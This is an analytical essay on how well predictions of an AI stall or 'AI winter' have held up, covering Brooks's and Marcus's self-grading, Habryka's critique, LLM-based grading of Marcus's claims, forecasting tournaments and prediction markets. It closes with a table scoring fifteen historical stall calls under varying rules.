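Brooks also predicted in 2018 that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) counted this as correct because large language models had become the next big thing in 2023. Brooks agrees in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He points out that he had also expected the key paper to exist by 2018, and that the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind these models, came out in 2017. He concedes that he was lucky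 with the date and had no idea the big thing would be language models.

But language models are a form of deep learning. Shortly before the period his prediction covered, Brooks complained that all the candidates, including transformers, seemed to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would be terribly disappointed and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. By that standard, he correctly predicted that something big would arrive, but was wrong that it would lie beyond deep learning.

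Brooks's later grading depends more on judgement. At the start of 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened, but not in the way people had promised. Waymo's taxis, for example, have no driver on board, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. His distinction is reasonable, because companies originally promised cars that needed no such help. But he hasn't said how much help is too much, so critics can accuse him of changing his standards after the fact.

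Brooks has also changed a definition in a way that made one of his predictions easier to disprove. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 major American cities before 2028, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he decided to count services with remote helpers. He still marked the prediction correct, about 18 months early, because Waymo was in only five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also graded six other predictions before their dates, and 19 remain open.

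In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions overall had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic. This describes the 2018 tables fairly, but he made his clearest predictions of a stall later. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he predicted that the novelty of large language models would wear off as people found it hard to deliver on the hype, but he didn't say in what year.

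A year later, IFLScience's *The AI winter is coming in 2024, a top scientist predicts* (2024) reported that Brooks expected a period of stagnation. If he meant 2024, he was wrong, since Epoch's index began rising faster that April and OpenAI announced o3 that December. But the date is in IFLScience's headline, and a careful grader would go by Brooks's own wording.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

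On March 10, 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for that year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, for a critique.

Habryka wrote the opposite of nearly every prediction and asked whether the original or the opposite better described what had happened. This method helps with vague predictions, which can seem true until someone states what would have made them false. He gave a true prediction 1, a false one 0, and a score in between when the evidence was mixed.

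| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's inversion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | A massive advance in the leading models | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't often have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | A leading company can make a lot of money without much worry about rivals | 0.8 |
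| No robust solution to hallucinations (a model's invented statements) | None given | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost no adoption, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, or profits shared by very few or very many companies | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **3.25 out of 7** |

Habryka thought 4 out of 7 would also be defensible, but 5 would be hard to justify. Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and biased.

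To check the number of models, Habryka used an Epoch AI list of models trained with about as much computation as GPT-4. He counted more than 20 from 2024, made by more than ten companies. Marcus replied that only about two such models had existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised when he said they would become widespread. He was right that the number would grow, but it reached about twice the upper limit of his range. Another participant pointed out that "seven or more" would have been correct.

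They disagreed most about whether there had been a massive advance. Habryka thought the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was the biggest since the transformer. Marcus replied that almost everyone had expected GPT-5 soon, that he had taken a risk by predicting it would not come, and that he deserved credit for using a specific measure.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, partly support Marcus. In January 2024, bettors on one market put the chance that GPT-5 would be released before January 2025 at 76%, but it came out in August 2025. Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 was therefore risky, and it was correct.

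But his headline claim was that there would be no massive advance, and he put GPT-5 in brackets after it. OpenAI chose the name, and if it had called o1 "GPT-5", the prediction about GPT-5 would have been graded differently for the same model. Nobody had agreed on how large a gain would count as massive, but Epoch's index rose faster that year, so it is hard to say that the leading models stood still. Habryka's grade is better supported on the claim as a whole, though a fair grader could give partial credit for GPT-5.

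The prediction of "modest lasting adoption" shows a weakness in the inversion test, because the opposite of an ambiguous prediction is also ambiguous. The phrase could mean that few companies would adopt AI or that few would keep using it. Habryka scored the prediction 0 because companies everywhere were trying to use AI, and another participant cited surveys in which use by firms or lawyers was growing 38% to 78% a year. Marcus replied that a company's trial project is not adoption. The growth figures don't settle the question, since AI use can grow quickly and still be uncommon.

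The test also doesn't account for how likely each prediction was to come true when it was made. One participant proposed a more precise version of the disputed claim, that no system released in 2024 would use larger-scale pre-training to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He thought this version would have been fairly clearly correct but uncontroversial among people he knew. It would have been a safer prediction for Marcus, but he would have earned less credit for it.

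Only one of Marcus's predictions, that there would be no massive advance, predicts a stall. It covers less than a year and is judged by capability. Marcus's and Habryka's grades for the full set of predictions differ by 3.75 points out of seven, but they disagree completely on this one. Marcus's hit rate on stall predictions is therefore 100% by his own grading and 0% by Habryka's.

The creator of a prediction market called *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* considered Marcus's grading of his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable". To try to avoid such disputes, the creator promised to settle the market by some kind of general consensus and not to bet in it. This removes one conflict of interest, but people may still not agree on how to grade a vague prediction.

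Marcus scored himself almost as highly the next year, counting 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (Marcus). One of the 17 was that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025. This was worth saying because it contradicted Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of that year. But anyone who had made the same prediction every year since the 1950s would have been right nearly every time, and the prediction could be right even in a year when AI improved enormously.

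### More than 2,000 claims graded by machine

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) covers everything Marcus had published on his Substack newsletter, 474 posts going back to May 2022. Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims that he considered testable and had language models score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. He concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong when the evidence was checkable, and that Marcus's best work was specific and technical.

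Goldblatt used two separate procedures and then combined the results. Claude scored all 2,218 claims from its own judgement. As a more conservative check, ChatGPT grouped claims into 164 themes and compared them with documentation from AI companies. Goldblatt reported that the two sets of results agreed on the clearest groups of claims, including security flaws and the predictions of a bubble, but differed on borderline cases.

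He explained these methods in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces. He also gave results for two subjects there:

| Subject | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 120 | 57% supported, or about 68 claims |
| An AI bubble | 63 | 41% contradicted, or about 26 claims |

The two percentages measure different things. The 37 or so bubble claims that the models didn't mark as contradicted were not all correct, since an undated prediction of a crash may still be open. To contradict such a claim, a model has to supply a deadline that Marcus never gave, which here was in effect the day of the grading. One reader answered "yet" to the statement on Goldblatt's page that the crash had not come. A model that graded the same claims just after a steep fall in AI share prices might have contradicted fewer of them.

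The 63 claims are also not independent, because Marcus repeated the same opinions in many posts. Goldblatt noted that claims like "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" became more frequent even as the evidence against them grew. A score that counts every repetition therefore depends on how often Marcus wrote about a subject as well as how often he was right about it.

### Whether language models can do the grading

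Goldblatt warned on his page that no human had verified the verdicts. A Hacker News commenter objected that the verdicts might therefore be worthless. Goldblatt called this a fair critique but replied that the two procedures agreed on the clearest groups and that he had published the data so people could check it. The commenter answered that Goldblatt was asking strangers to do work he should have done himself.

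Another reader pointed out that the dataset didn't show what evidence supported a 2023 claim the models had marked as supported. The claim was that Tesla's names for its driving software mislead customers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that evidence existed, such as official investigations and documented crashes, but that the Claude procedure had stored only verdicts, without reasons or sources. He also accepted that having language models judge claims about language models is circular. He called the result "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict", useful for spotting patterns across groups of claims but not for checking any one of them.

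In *Beyond Benchmarks*, researchers from the fact-checking company Lenz and academic colleagues tested how much such verdicts depend on the choice of model. They asked five leading models to rate 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". All five gave usable answers on 997 claims, but chose the same verdict on only 37% of these. On 23%, at least two models were two or more steps apart, as with "True" and "Mixed". Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the companies whose models Goldblatt used, chose the same verdict 67% of the time.

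The study summarised agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The formula gives small differences, such as between "True" and "Mostly True", less weight than large ones. The five models scored 0.77, so their disagreement was 23% of what chance would have produced. They agreed fairly well overall but could still give different verdicts on a particular claim.

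All the models agreed about half the time when the majority verdict was "True" or "False", but only about a tenth of the time for the verdicts in between. This is a problem for grading skeptics, because many of their claims are partly true or vaguely worded. If two models disagreed on a third of Goldblatt's 63 bubble claims, that would be 21 claims, nearly as many as he reported as contradicted. This is only an illustration, because he says his models agreed well on these claims, and he used a different scale.

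*Beyond Benchmarks* measured agreement rather than accuracy, because no human had established the correct verdicts. Models that agree can share a mistake, especially if they learned from the same articles. A better check on Goldblatt's results would be to have several people grade a random sample of the claims without seeing the models' verdicts. They would probably disagree too, as Marcus and Habryka did, but they could give reasons for others to examine.

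Grading by hand takes far longer, but it lets the grader examine the reasoning that connects one claim to another. Luu did this for another critic of the AI industry in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He accepts that Google made certain changes to its search engine, as one of its engineers had predicted, but denies that they caused the company to run out of room to grow, since they make Google more money. A model that graded only whether the changes had happened would have missed this error.

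### True claims about flaws and false predictions of a stall

Many of the claims that Goldblatt's models marked as supported are not evidence about whether AI will stall. One example, found by a reader of the dataset, is a remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Other claims are more serious, such as that language models state falsehoods or that attackers can trick them into ignoring instructions. These are useful criticisms, and Marcus deserves credit for making them, but they describe flaws in current systems, which may still be improving.

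Claims about flaws also outnumber predictions of a stall so heavily that the stall predictions barely affect Marcus's overall score. Only 63 of the 2,218 claims (2.8%) are about a bubble, and some of those may say only that AI companies are overvalued. If all 63 were right instead of all wrong, his overall share of correct claims would rise by less than three percentage points. A critic could therefore score well overall even if every stall prediction was wrong.

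A flaw can still contribute to a stall. Marcus argues, roughly, that unreliable systems will disappoint the companies that buy them, and that investors will then withdraw their money. Evidence that models hallucinate supports the first step, but the later steps need their own evidence, such as falling sales or cancelled projects. In 2024, for example, Marcus was right that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, and even Habryka gave him full marks for it, but reasoning models arrived the same year.

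## Surveys and tournaments with fixed resolution dates

Marcus and Habryka argued about what "massive advance" meant after both knew how the year had turned out. Surveys and forecasting tournaments settle the wording in advance. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, specifies its questions so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes will count, according to its *FAQ*. The organisers also keep every answer, so the record includes cautious forecasts as well as striking ones.

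For *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers contacted all 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. They received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. The four in five who did not reply could bias the result, but the researchers compared them with those who did and found no worrying difference. Collected quotations can't be checked this way, because there is no list of the people who said nothing.

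The fixed wording of a question can also rule out a stall. The same researchers resurveyed people who had answered a 2016 survey, asking again when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so anyone who expected funding to collapse had to set that expectation aside. The researchers then fitted the answers to curves that eventually reach 100% probability, although they acknowledged that some respondents may think such machines will never exist.

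### Steinhardt's forecasts of test scores

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind made predictions for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. They gave a probability for every range of scores as well as a central estimate, so Steinhardt could check what probability they had given the actual result.

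MATH contains mathematics competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tests cover recognising actions in videos and classifying small pictures altered to fool the system.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

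The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing them. MATH was the bigger surprise. The best score had been 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters didn't expect it to reach 52% until 2025, so nearly four years of expected progress happened in one year. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast was high. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a separate MATH forecast, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

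The set-up may have caused some of the error. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he did not blame the software for his MATH forecast, which he called "quite poor".

The MATH result also shows that a prediction's grade can depend on luck, even though a fixed date prevents arguments about when to grade it. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and a 2021 prediction that progress on MATH would stall until the following summer would have been right instead of badly wrong.

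For the next round, Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions in the summer of 2022. By June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The forecasters' range included the MATH result, but they again badly underestimated the MMLU result. Forecasters on Metaculus did much better, as did Steinhardt, who had by then registered his own forecasts. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th.

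In a separate tournament in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects) also predicted scores on AI benchmarks. At first the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because they hadn't noticed Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but both groups still underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

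None of these forecasts predicted stagnation, so counting them as false alarms would be a mistake. The MATH forecasters underestimated progress, but they still expected the score to nearly double in a year, from 6.9% to 12.7%. The forecast errors suggest that anyone who had predicted no progress on MATH or MMLU would have done worse.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of programming contest problems. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

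The median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

The test's problems change and a later set may be harder, which weakens the comparison. The institute acknowledges that future scores could be lower, though it will resolve the question at 33% or more. A reader added that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. A score of 14% is about two problems, so the experts' 2026 forecast was off by only three problems.

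Luck is still an unlikely explanation. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, if each problem were an independent trial. The true chance is somewhat higher because the record is the best score among several models, any of which could have been lucky.

The panel's other answers don't suggest that its members expected a winter. The median expert thought the world's largest data centres would have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, a fall of at least 8% from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. This is closer to a forecast of a stall, but value per employee can also fall because companies hire more people.

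LEAP also asked about the general pace of AI progress. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes, but changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panelist could expect that share and still be sure that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

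### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared 421 people's forecasts, made around the end of 2024, with what happened in 2025. Most participants came through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
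|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

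The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole error, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year and many had assumed it would double or triple.

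Nearly all the technical questions were about benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback, unlike real research on a large codebase. A skeptic who expects AI to do well on benchmarks but stall in ordinary work could therefore agree with every benchmark forecast in the table.

Metaculus asked a wider range of questions, and its forecasters erred in both directions. Of 69 AI questions with outcomes between early 2021 and early 2023, 32 were about benchmark results. AI did better than the median forecast on 20 of these, worse on 11 and as forecast on one. Another 17 questions asked how many papers on topics such as computer vision would appear on a research website, and the forecasters guessed too high on 15. For instance, they assumed that the number of papers on language processing would keep growing exponentially, but it was well below their forecasts.

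They also failed to predict a fall in share prices. Their median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, but the value as the question measured it was $1.05 trillion, a result they had given about a 1% chance. Technology shares had slumped in 2022 for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do, but the fall would have counted as a stall under a market criterion.

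Scores on some of the tests stopped rising. The best result on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% in June 2021 and still 90.94% in February 2023, against a median forecast of 91.85%. Language models improved a great deal in those twenty months, so the more likely explanation is that researchers had moved on to other tests. Forecasters made the opposite error in early 2021, when they expected the record on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, to hardly change before mid-June. A new paper broke the record within weeks of the question closing. The COCO forecast came close to a prediction of stagnation, but it covered only one test and four months.

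These outcomes are few, and nearly all come from years when AI was improving quickly, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters would recognise the start of a real stall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test whether people's probabilities are accurate. It adds that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years, which makes it hard to ask the same question for long.

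### Questions about a winter or a crash

A few questions have been more directly about a stall. In June 2018, the month after Piekniewski published his essay, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users to predict the value of an index he had devised for the end of 2021, in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632, and the result was −0.5. The forecast was fairly close in absolute terms, but it can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm without a definition of which index values mean a winter.

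Questions about investment have a similar problem. In January 2023, Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023) set a threshold of $300 billion, to be checked against the 2023 figure in the 2024 AI Index report. The answer could be "no" even if investment had risen.

The clearest resolved prediction of a stall comes from the State of AI Report, which an investor writes. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off over the next year because companies would struggle to find customers for them. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, and the report graded its prediction a miss. This was a false alarm about one approach, judged by funding over one year.

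Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has several markets on an AI crash. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* resolves "yes" under either of two conditions:

- The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies suffer a sustained fall of at least 20% from their peak value during any three consecutive months of 2026.
- The Nasdaq-100 share index falls by at least 15% over such a period, and major financial media explicitly blame a bursting AI bubble or something similar.

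The Manifold market put the chance of a crash at 36% in December 2025 and 25% by March 2026. Both figures mean that a crash was less likely than not, so neither counts as a prediction of a stall. Chollet, by contrast, had suggested that the bubble would burst that year. The market was due to close on December 31, after the November sell-off. Its rules don't make clear whether a "sustained" fall has to last three months or only happen within three months, and share prices had recovered much of their losses by December 2.

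Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* stood at 39% in April 2026, but its criteria are stricter. At least three major news outlets must describe a sustained downturn as an AI crash or an equivalent, and the downturn must come mainly from the AI sector rather than the wider economy. It can be either a fall of at least 30%, lasting three months, in the shares of at least three leading companies, or a documented reduction in venture funding. Since the criteria differ, the 39% can't be read as an update of the 25%.

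A probability such as 25% also needs a different kind of grade. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 25% forecast scores 0.56 if the bubble bursts and 0.06 if it doesn't. A person who says it will definitely burst scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. As with Grunewald's 5%, checking whether 25% is accurate would require many resolved questions about AI crashes, and Manifold has only a few, which overlap.

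Only one of these markets includes a test of capability. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* resolves yes only if people take significant actions intended to pause AI development and growth in capabilities appears to pause for at least 12 months. Its probability was 24% in September 2025. Under the rules, the decision will be subjective, and unintended stalls, the kind most skeptics have predicted, don't count.

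In two other markets, listed in September 2024 beside Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*, people bet on whether any of several named researchers would claim that AI was in a winter. Bettors gave a 42% chance that one would do so before 2028 and a 65% chance before 2030. Judging by their titles, both markets depend on what a researcher claims, so either could resolve "yes" while AI was still advancing.

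## How the hit rate changes with the rules, the sources and the horizon

Two people can grade the same predictions and get almost opposite results. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", or off by a year or two, for a score of 86%. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited, as it stood at the time, and reports in *Futurist predictions* that 7% were accurate. Kurzweil would have scored 78% even without the near misses, so most of the gap must come from how generously each man read the predictions and the facts.

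People still discuss only a few dozen predictions of AI stagnation, so changing one rule can shift their hit rate a lot.

### Fifteen calls scored

The table below scores 15 predictions, made between 1960 and 2023, that AI would stall. They are illustrative rather than representative, because people still quote them, and some of the early ones are famous because they came true.

For the funding score, a call is a hit if an AI winter began after the year of the call and by the end of the horizon. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) gives the usual starting years, 1974 and 1987. For recent years, the table counts a winter if annual global investment in AI fell by at least 50%, the test Grunewald (2023) applied to his own forecast in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. He acknowledged on LessWrong that this test is broader than the word "winter" suggests, but the fall in investment in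 2022 was still too small to meet it.

For the capability score, a call is a hit if the thing its author described as stuck, or about to get stuck, made little progress for some years, starting within the horizon. Deciding this takes judgement, and another grader could reasonably disagree about several calls.

A call that is a hit at one horizon is also a hit at every longer one. A horizon that ends in 2026 counts as complete. Each call in the table has three letters, which give its scores at 5, 10 and 20 years. H means a hit, F a false alarm and U unresolved.

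| Call | Form | Funding | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Open-ended | F F H | H H H |
| Shannon, 1963 | Conditional | F F H | H H H |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Open-ended | F H H | F H H |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Open-ended | F H H | H H H |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Hedged | H H H | H H H |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Open-ended | H H H | H H H |
| Winston, 1982 | Conditional | H H H | F F F |
| McDermott, 1984 | Hedged | H H H | F F F |
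| Minsky and Schank, 1984 | Open-ended | H H H | H H H |
| Brooks, 1991 | Open-ended | F F F | H H H |
| Marcus, 2018 | Hedged | F U U | F U U |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | Open-ended | F U U | F U U |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Open-ended | F U U | F U U |
| Marcus, 2022 | Hedged | U U U | U U U |
| Eden, about 2023 | Open-ended | U U U | U U U |
| **Hits among resolved calls** | | **5/13, 7/10, 9/10** | **7/13, 8/10, 8/10** |

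Judged by funding, the hit rate is 38% at five years, 70% at ten and 90% at twenty. Judged by capability, it is 54%, 80% and 80%. The five-year rates are fairly close, but 6 of the 13 resolved predictions were right by one criterion and wrong by the other. Bar-Hillel, for example, said that high-quality automatic translation was stuck. At five years he was right by capability but wrong by funding, because no general AI winter began until 14 years after he wrote.

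Dreyfus's report came out nine years before the usual starting date of the first AI winter, so judged by funding, it is a false alarm at five years and a hit at ten. It does better judged by public mood. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that mentions of artificial intelligence in books stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily through 1980. That stall falls within what people usually call AI's golden age. By these counts, Dreyfus would have been right almost at once, and Lighthill, writing in 1973, would have been wrong at five years.

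Several other grades depend on a single year. Shannon wrote in 1963, so his ten-year window ended in 1973, one year too early for a hit. Winston's 1982 warning is a hit at five years only if the second winter began by 1987. Mitchell puts its start about five years after McDermott's 1984 warning, or around 1989. With that date, Winston's warning becomes a false alarm and the five-year hit rate falls from 38% to 31%.

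The capability grades for Dreyfus and Lighthill depend on what they thought had stalled. Both doubted that existing research was leading to machines with general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that at the end of the 1970s such a machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". That would put the start of the stagnation at about 1970 or soon after, which is a little late for Dreyfus on a five-year horizon but early enough for Lighthill.

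Winston and McDermott warned about AI as a whole, and parts of it kept advancing after 1987. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DARPA's speech recognition work went well while its other projects disappointed, and that a vehicle laboratory it funded at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later self-driving cars. Someone who thought expert systems mattered more than this work could count both warnings as hits, which would raise the five-year capability rate from 54% to 69%.

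Pesenti's prediction was narrower than his remark about hitting a wall suggests. According to the *Wired* article quoted in Mind Matters (2019), he said companies should not expect to keep making progress just by building bigger deep learning systems with more data and computing power. The table marks this as a false alarm because much bigger systems, including GPT-4, brought large gains within five years. But in November 2024, a few weeks before the five years ended, Sutskever said the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, so a lenient grader could count Pesenti's prediction as a hit.

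Piekniewski is easier to grade because he made a claim about money. In *The AI winter is well on its way*, the VentureBeat version of his essay, he took Yann LeCun's move from head of research to chief scientist at Facebook as one of several early signs that companies were losing interest. That same year, venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups, over 70% more than in 2017, according to *AI Winter Sets In*.

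### Changing one rule at a time

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the first table and leaves everything else alone.

| Rule | Funding, 5 years | Funding, 10 years | Capability, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5/13 (38%) | 7/10 (70%) | 7/13 (54%) |
| Leave out hedged and conditional calls | 2/8 (25%) | 4/6 (67%) | 5/8 (63%) |
| Leave out ALPAC and Lighthill | 4/11 (36%) | 5/8 (63%) | 5/11 (45%) |
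| Leave out ALPAC, Lighthill and *Perceptrons* | 3/10 (30%) | 4/7 (57%) | 4/10 (40%) |
| Count people instead of statements | 6/14 (43%) | 8/11 (73%) | 8/14 (57%) |
| Count only five famous early calls | 3/5 (60%) | 5/5 (100%) | 3/5 (60%) |
| Count no winter in the 1970s | 3/13 (23%) | 3/10 (30%) | 7/13 (54%) |

**Wording.** A grader who excluded every open-ended, hedged or conditional prediction would have none left to count. Only Shannon and McDermott mentioned a number of years, and Shannon made an exception for a genuine breakthrough in neurophysiology. McDermott asked his audience to suppose that "five years from now" the Pentagon's computing programme had collapsed, Japan had given up its own, every start-up had failed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. Haigh thinks this was happening by the end of the decade, just as McDermott had described it. People remember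 McDermott for foreseeing the AI winter, but he had called this scenario a worst case and "unlikely".

Leaving out only the hedged and conditional calls lowers the five-year hit rate for funding to 25%, because it removes three of the five hits. The drop may be partly an accident of which calls remain. But a forecaster who says that something may happen runs less risk of being wrong than one who says it will, and historians seem willing to credit either one if it happens.

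**Calls that helped to cause a cut.** Removing ALPAC and Lighthill barely changes the five-year hit rate for funding, since one was a false alarm and the other a hit. There is a good case for removing Lighthill in particular. Haigh writes that the funder commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the funder already had the cut in mind. Haigh also considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory caused a wider collapse. If it did not, there is more reason to count the report as a forecast of what happened outside Britain, though Lighthill did not intend it as one.

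*Perceptrons* is harder to judge because nobody commissioned it to justify a cut, but support for neural networks dwindled after it appeared. Removing it too leaves 3 hits in 10 predictions at the five-year horizon, all of them warnings from 1982 to 1984.

**People or statements.** Counting each person once, by their earliest call, makes little difference here. Only Minsky and Marcus have two calls in the table, though the change also gives Papert and Schank their own entries. (The ALPAC committee counts as one person.) Repetition would matter much more in a list that included everything a prolific critic had written, because one person's opinion about one event could account for most of the score. For example, Dave Goldblatt found 63 claims about an AI bubble in Marcus's newsletter. If each had its own entry and funding did not collapse within any of their five-year horizons, the hit rate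 would fall from 5/13 to 5/76, or 7%. If funding collapsed in time for all of them, the rate would rise to 68/76, or 89%.

Accounts of the AI winters are most likely to mention five early predictions, those of Dreyfus, ALPAC, Minsky and Papert, Lighthill, and McDermott. All five count as hits at ten years when judged by funding. A list of predictions by the skeptics whom AI's supporters most like to mock would probably include Piekniewski's and both of Marcus's, and its five-year hit rate would so far be 0 out of 2.

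**The disputed first winter.** If Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, the ten-year hit rate for funding falls from 70% to 30%, the largest fall in the table. Without a winter in 1974, the predictions by Dreyfus and ALPAC are false alarms at all three horizons, because their twenty-year horizons ended in 1985 and 1986, and the second winter began in 1987.

The dispute is partly about whose money to count. Most US federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense, according to the National Academies. Haigh writes that DARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. A cut at DARPA could therefore sharply reduce the world's total spending on AI but have little effect on most AI researchers, who worked elsewhere. A grader may find a winter in the 1970s by adding up dollars but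 not by counting funded researchers.

### What a random caller would score

A hit rate of 38% has to be compared with the chance rate, which is the hit rate expected from predictions of a winter made in random years from 1960 onwards. With a five-year horizon, the last year that can count is 2021, because a prediction made then is judged up to 2026. That leaves 62 possible years. A prediction succeeds if it was made in one of the five years before 1974 or the five before 1987, so the chance rate is 10/62, or 16%.

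| Horizon | Years that can count | Years that produce a hit | Chance rate | With no winter in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1960–2021 (62) | 1969–73 and 1982–86 (10) | 16% | 8% |
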